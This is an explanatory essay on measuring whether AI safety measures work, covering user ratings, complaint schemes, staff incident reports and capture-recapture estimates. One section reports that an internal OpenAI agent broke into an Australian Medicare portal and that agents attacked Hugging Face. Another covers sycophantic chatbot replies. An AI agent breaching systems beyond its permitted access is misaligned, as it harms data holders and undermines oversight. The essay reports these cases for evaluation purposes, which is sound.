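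Among conversations with user feedback, those the team flagged as having moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline, for all three types. Elsewhere in the data, some users sent messages the chatbot had written for them and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", and a rating given before that point would not reflect the regret.

This evidence has limits. The study is observational, and the people who leave feedback may differ from those who don't. Flagged conversations are more often about personal matters, so users might rate them highly because they are grateful for help with something important, regardless of the quality of that help. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues worked from single transcripts and could not follow anyone over time. The share of flagged conversations in the feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025,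 but they do not attribute the rise to any particular model, because the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. They also acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else, which is harder to call a mistake.

Even so, the finding is a serious problem for judging a safety measure by approval. Suppose a developer changes its model so that it stops telling a user whether her husband is a narcissist and instead asks what she wants to do. If users enjoyed getting those verdicts, the thumbs-up rate will fall because the change worked. An operator that measures safety by approval would undo the change. Ratings are still good evidence of whether people like a product, and a large drop may be a sign that users are about to leave for a less careful one.

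### Complaints and aggregated reporting

The number of complaints is the number of incidents multiplied by the reporting rate. If a filter cuts incidents by 60%, complaints will still go up if the reporting rate rises to more than 2.5 times its old level. To interpret a change in complaints, evaluators need some idea of how the reporting rate changed.

Small changes to a reporting form can greatly change the number of completed reports. Bejar says his team at Facebook rebuilt the questions teenagers answered when reporting a problem. At first, only 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds who started the process finished it. The team tested its wording with teenagers and asked what had happened, how they felt and how strongly, so that it could offer suitable help. Eventually 82% finished, although the new version had more steps and covered more kinds of problem. If the same number of teenagers had started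 each version, completed reports would have risen more than sevenfold without any change in what happened to them.

Complaints are much better at revealing problems that nobody thought to measure. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) proposes a way to use them systematically. Its starting example is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after about a week of complaints online. Social media exposed the problem because the fault affected almost everyone and the screenshots were funny or shocking. The researchers point out that a fault could go unnoticed if it affects only a small group and makes for a dull post.

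In one scheme, people who use a particular AI system, or are affected by it, submit reports of specific experiences. An administrator combines the reports over time to build a picture of how the system behaves, and commits to acting when the reports show certain patterns. The administrator can be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity.

The proposed systems for reporting AI errors are based on VAERS, the US system that collects reports of illness after vaccination. A single report of heart inflammation after a vaccine proves little, since people also fall ill for other reasons. When such reports come in more often than usual, the authorities investigate. In one proposed AI version, hospital clinicians would report errors by software that writes up their appointments. Together, the reports might show that the software tends to make mistakes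 when a patient has to take medicine on a schedule, and the hospital could warn its staff and tell the supplier.

Dai and colleagues distinguish their proposed scheme from public databases of AI incidents, which mostly collect news stories about many different systems, and from bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults and usually deal with each fault separately. As far as they know, no public scheme like theirs is in mainstream use for AI.

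The scheme's strength for judging a safety measure is the detail in its reports. The total number of reports will usually be unreliable, for the reasons above, but the share of each type is somewhat more reliable. If complaints about self-harm halve as a share of all complaints after the schools add a filter, a general rise in pupils' willingness to complain can't explain the drop. The share could still mislead if pupils had become more willing to report other problems in particular, or if the filter had caused many new complaints about blocked homework questions.

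Dai and colleagues analyzed posts on a ChatGPT forum and found that descriptions of using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have spotted the growth almost as it happened. But the researchers say that posts cannot support stronger claims about what caused the growth or how common such use is, because nobody outside OpenAI has the true usage figures to compare them with. An operator can use complaints to decide where to look, then use a survey or a sample of logs to estimate how big the problem is.

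### Asking people whether something helped

Operators often ask users whether a change helped. This is harder to answer than a question about what happened to them, because users have to guess what would have happened without the change, and they do not always guess well.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared programmers' estimates of how much time AI tools saved them with the measured effect. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 real tasks on software they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39% longer.

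The result is out of date as a measure of AI tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR reported on a larger follow-up that began in August 2025. Programmers from the first trial now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, though the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits seemed to be 4% faster, again with an interval that included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which would tend to remove the tasks where AI helps most.

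So the programmers' belief that AI sped them up may have become true since. The first trial still shows that skilled people could be wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, even when judging work they had just done. Programmers can at least time their work, but a pupil can't tell whether a filter has spared her a harmful reply, because she never sees the replies it blocked.

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, an older and more troubling case from crime prevention, began in Massachusetts in 1939. Researchers paired boys with similar backgrounds and tossed a coin to decide which of each pair would get help. A counsellor visited each helped boy about twice a month, for five years on average, and many of the boys also received tutoring, medical care or a place at a summer camp. Joan McCord traced the men three decades later for *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*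 (1978). About two-thirds of the helped men who answered her questionnaire said the programme had been good for them, and some thought it had kept them out of prison.

The records did not support this. About equal numbers of men from the two groups had been convicted of a crime. Among those with a criminal record, 78% of the helped men had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67% of the others. The helped men were also more likely to show signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness, and those who had died were younger at death on average.

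McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, and a few differences of this size could arise by chance, so it's safer to conclude that the programme did not help than that it did harm. The men answered honestly. They remembered a kind adult who took an interest in them, but they could not know how their lives would have gone without him. McCord could estimate this because the groups had been assigned by coin toss. She could not have learned it by questioning the men, however carefully.

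People's standards can shift even when they report only on themselves. West, Kraft and colleagues (2016), in *Promise and Paradox*, surveyed nearly 1,400 eighth-grade pupils in Boston about traits such as self-control, conscientiousness and grit. Within a school, pupils who rated themselves higher tended to have better attendance and to improve more on tests. Yet pupils at popular charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, rated themselves lower than pupils elsewhere, although their test results had improved more.

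The most likely explanation is *reference bias*: people judge themselves by the standards around them. At a strict school, a pupil whose classmates always hand in homework on time may consider herself disorganised if she is late once a month. The researchers could not entirely rule out that the charter schools actually weakened these traits, but that would be hard to reconcile with pupils' better attendance and results.

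Reference bias can make a safety measure look useless or even harmful. If a school adds a filter and also teaches pupils what a harmful reply looks like, they may start to object to replies they would have accepted a month earlier. Questions about concrete events reduce the problem. The answer to "Did the chatbot tell you how to eat less than a doctor would advise?" depends less on a pupil's standards than the answer to "Did you meet a harmful reply?" Survey researchers also use *anchoring vignettes*, short invented cases that every respondent rates. If pupils rate the same three sample replies as more harmful in May than they did in January, their standards have changed, and the analyst can partly adjust for this.

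### What the pupil survey can rule out

In the invented school example, the share of pupils who reported a harmful reply rose from 6% to 7%, with 1,500 pupils in each survey. For two independent random samples, the standard error of the difference is:

*√(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,500 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 1,500) ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points*

The change is therefore +1 point, with a 95% interval from about −0.8 to +2.8. The head teacher can't conclude that things got worse, because the interval includes zero. But a fall of more than about 13% in the share of pupils reporting a harmful reply is hard to reconcile with these answers, because the lower end of the interval is a drop of 0.8 points from 6%. If that share had fallen by 60%, in line with the log, only about 36 pupils would have said yes in the second survey.

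The interval is somewhat too narrow, because pupils at the same school share lessons, teachers and rumours, so their answers aren't independent. If it were 50% wider, it would include a fall of up to about 27%, which is still less than half of the fall in the log.

A 60% fall in harmful *replies* could nevertheless leave the share of affected *pupils* almost unchanged. Suppose that each affected pupil used to see five harmful replies a month, and that the filter now has a 60% chance of stopping each one. The chance that it stops all five is 8%, so 92% of these pupils would still see at least one. The share would drop from 6% to 5.5%, which is inside the interval. The pupils would be better off, but a yes-or-no question would barely show it. Asking how often it happened, as BEEF did in its follow-up questions, would have been better.

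The log provides a rough check on this explanation. If 6% of pupils each saw five harmful replies a month, the average across all pupils would be 0.3. At 40 flagged replies per 100,000, the average pupil would have to read 750 replies a month, or about 35 every school day, to reach that figure. That is a lot for a tutoring chatbot, so repeated exposure is unlikely to be the whole explanation unless the detector misses most of what pupils find harmful.

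It's also possible that most of the "yes" answers had little to do with harm. If 5% of pupils say yes whatever happens, because they are joking, misread the question or resent being told that an essay was weak, only about one percentage point of the original 6% reflects real harmful replies. Cutting that point by 60% would lower the total to about 5.4%, which is again inside the interval. The correction for false flags in the log also applies to survey answers.

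The schools could test for careless answers and shifting standards by also asking about something the filter cannot affect, such as whether the chatbot was slow. If complaints about speed rose too, but logged response times did not change, pupils had probably become more critical in general. If only reports of harmful replies rose, the schools would have more reason to believe the pupils and to look again at what the detector misses.

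## Reports from operators and front-line staff

In the invented school example, staff filed 12 incident reports a month before the filter and 30 a month after it. Teachers notice things that pupils may leave out of a survey, and they can describe what led up to them. But teachers never learn of many incidents, and they don't write down all the ones they do learn of. As with complaints, the number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that gets reported.

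The rise from 12 to 30 reports could mean that incidents became two and a half times as common, or that staff became two and a half times as likely to report each one. It could also fit the 60% fall in logged incidents, but only if the reporting rate rose to 6.25 times its old level. If staff were already reporting more than 16% of incidents, that would put the new rate above 100%, which is impossible. Even a rough estimate of the reporting rate can therefore rule out some explanations.

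### What moves the reporting rate

Effort is the most obvious influence on how often staff file reports. A report takes time that a teacher or nurse needs for other work, so a longer form means fewer reports. In *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), the children's advocacy group Fairplay makes the same complaint about Instagram's forms for users, saying that reporting often takes many steps and sometimes requires leaving the app.

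Fear of blame can also discourage reporting. According to Fairplay, Meta had known since 2012 that the word "report" put young users off, often because they feared getting themselves or someone else into trouble. Adults have similar worries. *Organisational reporting and learning systems*, which discusses Britain's National Health Service, calls fear of punishment a fundamental barrier to reporting. A teacher who persuaded her school to buy the chatbot may be slow to report that it upset a pupil.

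Payment can raise or lower the reported incident rate. A supplier that earns a bonus for a low incident count has a reason to classify doubtful cases as something else, while a school that gets a refund for each incident has a reason to report trivial ones. Payment can also distort claims of success. Under the Troubled Families Programme, the government paid English councils by results, and the councils claimed to have turned around about 99% of the families.

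A legal duty to report should raise the reporting rate for the events it covers, if the authorities have some chance of discovering unreported ones. If the law also punishes the event itself, a company has to weigh the penalty for failing to report against the penalty that reporting could bring.

Training teaches staff what counts as an incident and where to send the form. It can also change which incidents they report, because staff who learn to recognise mild cases will start to report them. If the schools had trained everyone a few months before adding the filter, the rise in reports would have been easier to interpret.

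### What hospital staff leave out

Hospitals offer some of the best evidence on under-reporting, because a patient's record often shows harm that nobody reported. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm in 795 patient records from three large US hospitals.

The first was the hospitals' own voluntary reporting systems. The second was a set of Patient Safety Indicators, which a computer calculates from the codes that hospitals assign when patients go home. The third was the Global Trigger Tool, in which trained staff search patient records for clues, such as an antidote or an order to stop a drug, and investigate each one. A doctor then checks their conclusions.

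| Method | Harmful events found | Share of all 393 | Events in the two gravest categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record review | 354 | 90% | 18 |
| Discharge codes | 35 | 9% | 4 |
| Staff reports | 4 | 1% | 0 |

The three counts add up to 393, so either no two methods found the same event or the researchers credited each event to only one method.

At one of the hospitals, a separate team checked everything on file about the same patients, including their earlier and later care. Compared with this fuller check, record review had identified 94.9% of the patients who came to harm, discharge codes 5.8% and staff reports none. Anyone relying on staff reports alone would have concluded that the hospital had harmed nobody in the sample, though record review found 161 events there.

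The 1% figure may understate how often staff report avoidable mistakes. Classen and colleagues counted any unintended injury from medical care that needed extra monitoring or treatment, whether or not it was preventable, and a nurse might not think of a known side effect as an incident. But this can hardly explain all of the underreporting, because staff also reported none of the 22 most serious events, eight of which were deaths. The institute that developed the Global Trigger Tool paid for part of the study, and all the researchers had ties to it. A 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, which the *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites, put voluntary reporting at about 4% of what trigger-based review finds, which is still very low.

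Different channels also pick up different problems. Levtzion-Korach, Frankel and colleagues compared five of them at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and CRICO's *Integrating Incident Data from Five Reporting Systems to Assess Patient Safety* (2010) summarises the results. Staff incident reports highlighted identification errors, especially mislabelled specimens. Communication problems appeared most often in patients' complaints and malpractice claims, and errors of clinical judgment appeared most often in the claims. Executives walking round the wards tended to hear about equipment and supplies. The fifth channel was the hospital's risk management department.

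The researchers found little overlap between the five sources. This may be partly because the malpractice claims ran from 1996 to 2006 while the other data covered 22 months. The pattern still makes sense, because a patient knows when nobody has explained her treatment but will never see a mislabelled tube in the laboratory. In *The elephant of patient safety*, a commentary on the same subject, Shojania (2010) considered 18 sources of safety data and concluded that no hospital should rely on only one of them.

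A fall in pupils' complaints and a rise in staff reports at the schools therefore need not conflict. Pupils might complain less about upsetting replies while teachers report more lessons in which the filter blocked a legitimate question. Someone has to read the reports to find out, because a monthly total doesn't show what they are about.

### When more reports are good news

If a hospital's staff report 1% of harmful events, persuading them to report 2% would double the number of reports without any increase in harm to patients. Managers would have twice as many accounts to learn from. A hospital may therefore welcome a rise in reports, especially if it has just made reporting easier or promised not to punish honest mistakes. A fall may be a worse sign than a rise if staff have stopped expecting anyone to act on their reports.

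The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Unpacking the "Black Box" of Incident Reporting* warns that more detailed incident data can alarm the public even while performance improves. An operator that encourages its staff to report incidents may look worse to outsiders than a competitor that doesn't.

However, a hospital can also excuse a real increase in harm by saying that its staff now report more. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* found no link between hospitals' mortality and their rates of reporting to England's national database, and advised against judging hospitals by how much they report. A high count is therefore not proof of either safety or danger. To tell whether harm has increased or staff are just reporting more of it, a hospital needs a second source that doesn't depend on staff deciding to file a report.

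### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

Biologists count fish using *capture-recapture*, the method of comparing two overlapping lists. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

Suppose the schools hire an independent reviewer to read the chatbot's logs and list the incidents in each period. The reviewer doesn't see the staff reports until the list is finished. The numbers throughout this example are invented.

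| Per month | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that staff reported | 12 | 30 |
| Incidents that the reviewer found | 40 | 40 |
| Incidents on both lists | 4 | 12 |
| Estimated reporting rate | 4 / 40 = 10% | 12 / 40 = 30% |
| Estimated total | 12 × 40 / 4 = 120 | 30 × 40 / 12 = 100 |

Before the filter, staff reported 4 of the reviewer's 40 incidents. If those 40 are representative, staff reported about 10% of all incidents, and their 12 reports imply a total of 120. After the filter, staff made 30 reports at a reporting rate of 30%, which implies a total of 100. The rise in reports would then come entirely from better reporting, and incidents would have fallen by about a sixth.

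But the totals rest on overlaps of 4 and 12, and small overlaps make unstable estimates. If the reviewer had matched three incidents in the first period instead of four, the estimated total would have been 160. Statisticians often prefer Chapman's version of the formula, which is less biased in small samples and still gives an answer when the overlap is zero. With *R* for staff reports, *V* for the reviewer's finds and *B* for incidents on both lists:

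*total = (R + 1)(V + 1) / (B + 1) − 1*

*variance = (R + 1)(V + 1)(R − B)(V − B) / [(B + 1)² (B + 2)]*

This gives about 106 incidents before the filter, with a standard error of 32, and 97 after it, with a standard error of 16. The estimated change is a fall of 9, with a standard error of √(32² + 16²), or about 36. A rough 95% interval runs from a fall of about 79 to a rise of about 62, which is wide enough to include both no change and a 60% fall.

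The schools can be a little more confident about the reporting rate. It rose from 10% to 30%, and the 95% interval for the increase is roughly 3 to 37 percentage points, so reporting probably improved, though perhaps not by much.

The schools could also use the review more simply, by assuming that the reviewer finds the same share of incidents in both periods and comparing the two counts of 40 directly. The counts could be equal by chance even if incidents had fallen by up to about 35%, but a 60% fall would be hard to reconcile with them. However, pupils might have learned to reword their requests after meeting the filter, in which case the reviewer may be missing a larger share of incidents than before.

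Capture-recapture requires that both lists cover the same schools and months, that every entry be a real incident, and that someone match the entries correctly. A teacher's note that "a Year 9 girl was upset by the chatbot on Tuesday" may be hard to link to a conversation in the log. Each missed match reduces the overlap between the lists and so inflates the estimated total.

The hardest condition to meet is independence, which means that an incident's presence on one list must not make it more or less likely to be on the other. This condition tends to fail for glaring incidents, because teachers and reviewers both notice them. Suppose there were really 240 incidents a month before the filter, 60 glaring and 180 subtle. Staff report 9 glaring and 3 subtle incidents, and the reviewer finds 25 and 15. Even if the two lists are independent within each group, the expected overlap is (9 × 25 /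 60) + (3 × 15 / 180) = 4. With that overlap, the schools would have exactly the figures in the table and would estimate 120 incidents, half the true number.

The estimated total will instead be too high when the two lists capture different kinds of incident, because few incidents will appear on both. This could happen if staff mostly report distress in the classroom and the reviewer mostly finds bad replies that pupils shrugged off. In the hospital study, record review found 354 events and staff reported 4. If no event was on both lists, Chapman's formula gives a total of 1,774. Yet the fuller check at one hospital suggested that record review had identified nearly all the patients who came to harm there.

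The schools could reduce the problem by estimating severe and mild incidents separately, though each estimate would have a smaller overlap and a larger standard error. A third list, such as complaints from parents, would let them test for some forms of dependence.

### When a company reports on itself

Teachers have little reason to hide a chatbot's failures, but companies often have reason to hide the failures of their own systems, and they decide what goes into a report. The best-known case is an incomplete report of a crash on 2 October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

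Cruise told the regulator, NHTSA, about the collision but left out that its taxi had then dragged the pedestrian. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a further $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December. A count of crash reports would have been correct, because there was one crash and Cruise reported it. But the report omitted the detail that mattered most for judging the software, because another driver caused the first impact while the taxi's software caused the dragging.

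Companies also report on whether their safety measures work. In September 2024 Meta introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram, which give teenagers stricter settings by default. Fairplay and its partners tested 47 of the 53 safety features Meta listed for young users. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta safety executive, ran the first round of tests in March 2025, and researchers from Cybersecurity for Democracy worked with him on the second in June and July. The testers set up accounts for fictional teenagers, parents and hostile strangers, and checked whether each feature did what Meta had promised.

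The testers rated 30 features red because they were no longer available or a user could get round them in under three minutes. Nine were yellow because they worked with serious limitations, and eight were green. In March, an adult could send a message to a teenager who didn't follow him, which Meta had said was impossible. The company appears to have fixed this later.

Meta rejected the findings. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Jeff Horwitz of Reuters that the report misrepresented how the tools work. He said the protections had reduced unwanted contact, late-night use of Instagram and the amount of sensitive material teenagers saw.

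Both sides could be right. Fairplay says it did not measure how often teenagers come to harm. A search filter that is easy to get round may still protect a teenager who never tries, and the report gave a yellow rating to any feature that reduced harm without preventing it. Fairplay also had an interest in the result, since it was campaigning for new legislation and two of the groups behind the report were founded by bereaved parents. But Meta is claiming an effect, and its statement gives no figures and does not describe the comparison group, so nobody outside the company can check the claim.

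Reuters' own reporting supports several of the testers' findings. Meta had blocked searches for "skinny thighs", a phrase associated with eating disorders, but a search from a teenager's test account returned such material when the space was left out. In internal documents, Meta's safety staff warned that the company had failed to maintain its systems for detecting content about self-harm and eating disorders. Stone said that Meta had since dealt with the staff's concerns about search terms. Front-line staff and company spokespeople may therefore disagree, so an evaluator who asks for "the operator's view" should find out whose view it is.

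*Broken, Buried, or Missing*, a Social Science Research Council report, found that 51 of 86 advertised child-safety features (59%) failed on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Fairplay rated 64% red in an earlier test, but the lower figure is not evidence of improvement because the two audits used different methods. The later one covered more platforms and failed any feature that was buried in the settings, while the earlier one could rate such a feature yellow.

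### Twelve weeks to report a breach

A company can also report late because it doesn't know what its own logs contain. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and messages that the Australian government released. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September.

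Notice came 83 days after the agent gained access and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The Australian government's own systems had also missed the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

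Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the incident through a review of misaligned behaviour, which it began after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. A burst of reports after such a review may therefore reflect more searching rather than more misbehaviour.

The delay between a breach and its notice can also mislead an evaluator. If OpenAI had tightened its controls in July and an evaluator had sorted incidents by date of notice, this breach would have counted against the new controls even though it happened before them. Sorting by the date of the event avoids this error but makes the latest months look safer than they were, because some of their incidents are still unreported. The evaluator has to wait for those reports or estimate from past delays how many are still to come.

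### What the law requires

OpenAI had no specific legal duty to tell Australia about the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify it, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). In November 2026 Albanese said the government would make reporting mandatory through a bill it plans to introduce in 2027. The published recommendation is more cautious, and is quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) as being that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting".

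In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. When Cruise filed its incomplete account, companies had one day to report a serious crash and ten days to update the report. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the first deadline to five days. Less serious crashes go into monthly reports if they meet a threshold for property damage. The order covers only crashes, so companies don't have to report a driverless car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. It also doesn't require them to report the miles they drive, which are needed to turn the crash counts into rates.

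Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, including data from the organisations that use it. Article 73 requires them to tell national authorities about serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to health or a breach of fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the company learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company must report once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, so a slow investigation may delay the report.

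These duties are not yet fully in effect. An amending law in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for some of them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies are unlikely to have to file Article 73 reports before those dates. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

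A tutoring chatbot might count as high-risk if it also assessed what pupils had learned. If so, its supplier would probably file more reports after December 2027 than before, even if the chatbot had not changed. Most of the harmful replies in the school example would still fall below the threshold for a serious incident.

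## Studies that compare sources on the same cases

An evaluator can learn how much to trust a source by checking it against another source on the same people or events, as Classen and colleagues did with 795 patient records. Psychologists have compared sources this way since at least the 1930s, usually by asking several people about the same child or colleague. They have found that sensible observers often agree only modestly, and that observers can agree strongly because they share a mistake.

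### Separating the construct from the method

Any score reflects both the construct and the method used to measure it. Pupils who dislike the chatbot may tick every complaint on a questionnaire, so answers about different problems correlate. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to detect this. Researchers measure at least two constructs ("traits", in psychology) by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table.

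This invented matrix shows correlations across the 40 schools. In this example, the schools ask every pupil about harmful replies and about reasonable questions that the filter blocked, and the supplier estimates the rate of each from its log.

| | Survey: harmful | Survey: blocked | Log: harmful | Log: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: harmful replies | (0.80) | | | |
| Survey: blocked questions | 0.65 | (0.80) | | |
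| Log: harmful replies | **0.40** | 0.20 | (0.90) | |
| Log: blocked questions | 0.15 | **0.45** | 0.30 | (0.90) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely a method's results match when it is repeated. The bold figures are correlations between two methods of measuring the same construct. Campbell and Fiske say these should be clearly above zero and higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by different methods, which here are 0.15 and 0.20. The invented data meet both conditions, but 40 schools is a small sample, so the 95% interval around 0.40 is wide, from about 0.10 to 0.63.

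The bold figures should also be higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method. The log meets this condition, since its two rates correlate at only 0.30, but the survey does not, since its two questions correlate at 0.65. A school's survey result on harmful replies therefore predicts its pupils' answers about blocked questions better than it predicts the school's logged rate of harmful replies. Pupils' general opinion of the chatbot probably affects both answers. Campbell and Fiske's remaining condition, that the constructs relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, needs at least three constructs to check.

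Campbell and Fiske found that real data rarely meet all of these conditions. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In another study, officers and their subordinates both rated the officers on 11 aspects of leadership. Only one aspect correlated more strongly with itself across the two groups than with any other aspect.

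Agreement was better in a study where staff, teammates and the people being assessed all rated 22 traits. It was best between staff and teammates, partly because the staff could see the teammates' ratings when they made their own. Similarly, if a teacher files an incident report because a pupil complained to her, her report and the pupil's survey answer are not independent observations.

When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest considering whether neither measures the construct, only one does, or the construct is not a single thing. The last possibility deserves attention for chatbots because upsetting replies, bad dieting advice and growing dependence could all count as harm, but there is no reason to expect a school with much of one to have much of the others.

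Low correlations can also come from small samples. The survey in the original example covered 1,500 pupils, or about 38 per school, so a typical school would have had two "yes" answers. Chance could easily account for most of the differences between schools. If the survey's reliability were 0.2 and the log's 0.9, the observed correlation would be about 0.42 even with perfectly correlated underlying rates.

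Even a good matrix doesn't show that two sources agree about a *change*. If the detector's sensitivity halved in every school after the filter went live, the log would still rank the schools in much the same order and the correlations would hardly move, but the log would greatly overstate the fall in harm. To judge the filter, the schools would need to compare the change in each source, school by school. Statisticians have since built more elaborate versions of the matrix, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* notes that these often fail to produce a solution and that researchers don't agree on how to set them up.

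### Parents, teachers and children

Child mental health has unusually many such comparisons, because clinicians routinely ask parents, teachers and children about the same child. De Los Reyes, Augenstein and colleagues (2015), in *The validity of the multi-informant approach*, combined 341 studies published between 1989 and 2014. On average, two informants' reports correlated at 0.28. The figure was 0.30 for outward problems such as aggression and 0.25 for inward ones such as anxiety.

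A correlation of 0.28 is low. Suppose that parents and teachers each named the 10% of children with the most problems. If the ratings followed a bell curve, only about a fifth of the children on the parents' list would also be on the teachers' list, compared with a tenth if both had chosen at random.

An earlier meta-analysis of 119 studies from 1960 to 1986 found the same average, according to De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues (2022) in *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*. Decades of improvements to questionnaires did not bring informants' reports into agreement. Informants agree more when they see the child in the same setting, as two parents do, and when the problem is easy to observe, according to the summary in *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM)*.

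The choice of informant can also change how well a treatment seems to work. In reviews of controlled trials, the estimated effect ranged from about 0.3 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect, to more than 0.8, a large one, depending on who filled in the questionnaire. Random assignment does not remove this problem, because it makes the groups comparable but does not determine whose ratings to believe.

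We shouldn't treat 0.28 as the normal figure for AI systems, because parents and teachers give a general impression of a child's behaviour over weeks or months. A pupil and a reviewer who judge the same chatbot reply share far more evidence, so they should agree more often. Comparing a teacher's impression of the chatbot with a pupil's private experience of it at home is closer to what these studies did.

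### When disagreement carries information

De Los Reyes and collaborators developed the Operations Triad Model to interpret such results. In *converging operations*, the sources agree, and researchers can draw the same conclusion from each. In *diverging operations*, they disagree because the behaviour really differs between the settings in which each informant sees it. In *compensating operations*, they disagree because of error or differences in method. The response depends on which applies. *German Parents and Educators of Two to Four-Year-Old Children as Informants* explains that researchers may reconsider their statistical methods if both reports are sound but the methods differ, or exclude a group of informants whose reports are neither reliable nor valid.

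Suppose a girl uses the tutoring chatbot for essays in class, and at home she asks it about losing weight. Her teacher has nothing to report, while the girl ticks "yes" in the survey. Both are right, and averaging their answers would hide the useful fact that the problem occurs at home. If she ticked "yes" as a joke, the same disagreement would result from an error in her answer.

Psychologists disagree about how often such gaps are meaningful. According to one theory, a depressed parent notices and remembers more of a child's bad behaviour, so the gap between the parent's and teacher's reports reflects the parent's mood. *Strategic objectives for improving understanding of informant discrepancies in developmental psychopathology research* (De Los Reyes, 2013) reviews evidence that mood explains very little of the gap. But De Los Reyes did not conclude that informants are unbiased. For instance,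 parents may be unwilling to admit that their child is disruptive, while a teacher reports it freely.

He also conceded that more than 50 years of research had established little beyond the fact that informants disagree, and that there was no convincing data that anyone could interpret the disagreement usefully. By 2022 he and his co-authors thought that 15 years of evidence supported treating the disagreement as meaningful. They called for a moratorium on analysing informants' reports with a statistical technique that treats differences between them as a flaw in the measurement. Their case is reasonable for children, whose behaviour does vary between home and school, but an evaluator can't assume from it that a particular chatbot survey's disagreement with other sources is also meaningful.

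There is a statistical objection too. The gap between two reports contains the errors of both, so it can be much less reliable than either. If the two scores have the same spread:

*reliability of the gap = (average reliability of the reports − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)*

If each report has a reliability of 0.5 and the two correlate at 0.28, the gap between them has a reliability of about 0.31. Nearly 70% of the variation in the gap would be noise, so an analyst who looked for a pattern in it would mostly be interpreting chance.

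The triad is also easy to misuse because it has a label for every possible result. An operator could call a survey result it likes "converging" and one it dislikes "a different perspective". The remedy is to predict the result beforehand. If pupils report more harm than staff because they use the chatbot at home, the gap should shrink when both groups describe only what happened during lessons. If the gap stays the same size, the difference in settings doesn't explain it.

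### Estimating error rates without a gold standard

An evaluator can't tell from correlations how often a source is wrong. If she had a *gold standard*, a method known to be right, she could check each source against it. Without one, she can use a latent class model, which treats the true status of each case as unknown and estimates the prevalence and error rates that best reproduce the pattern of agreement between sources.

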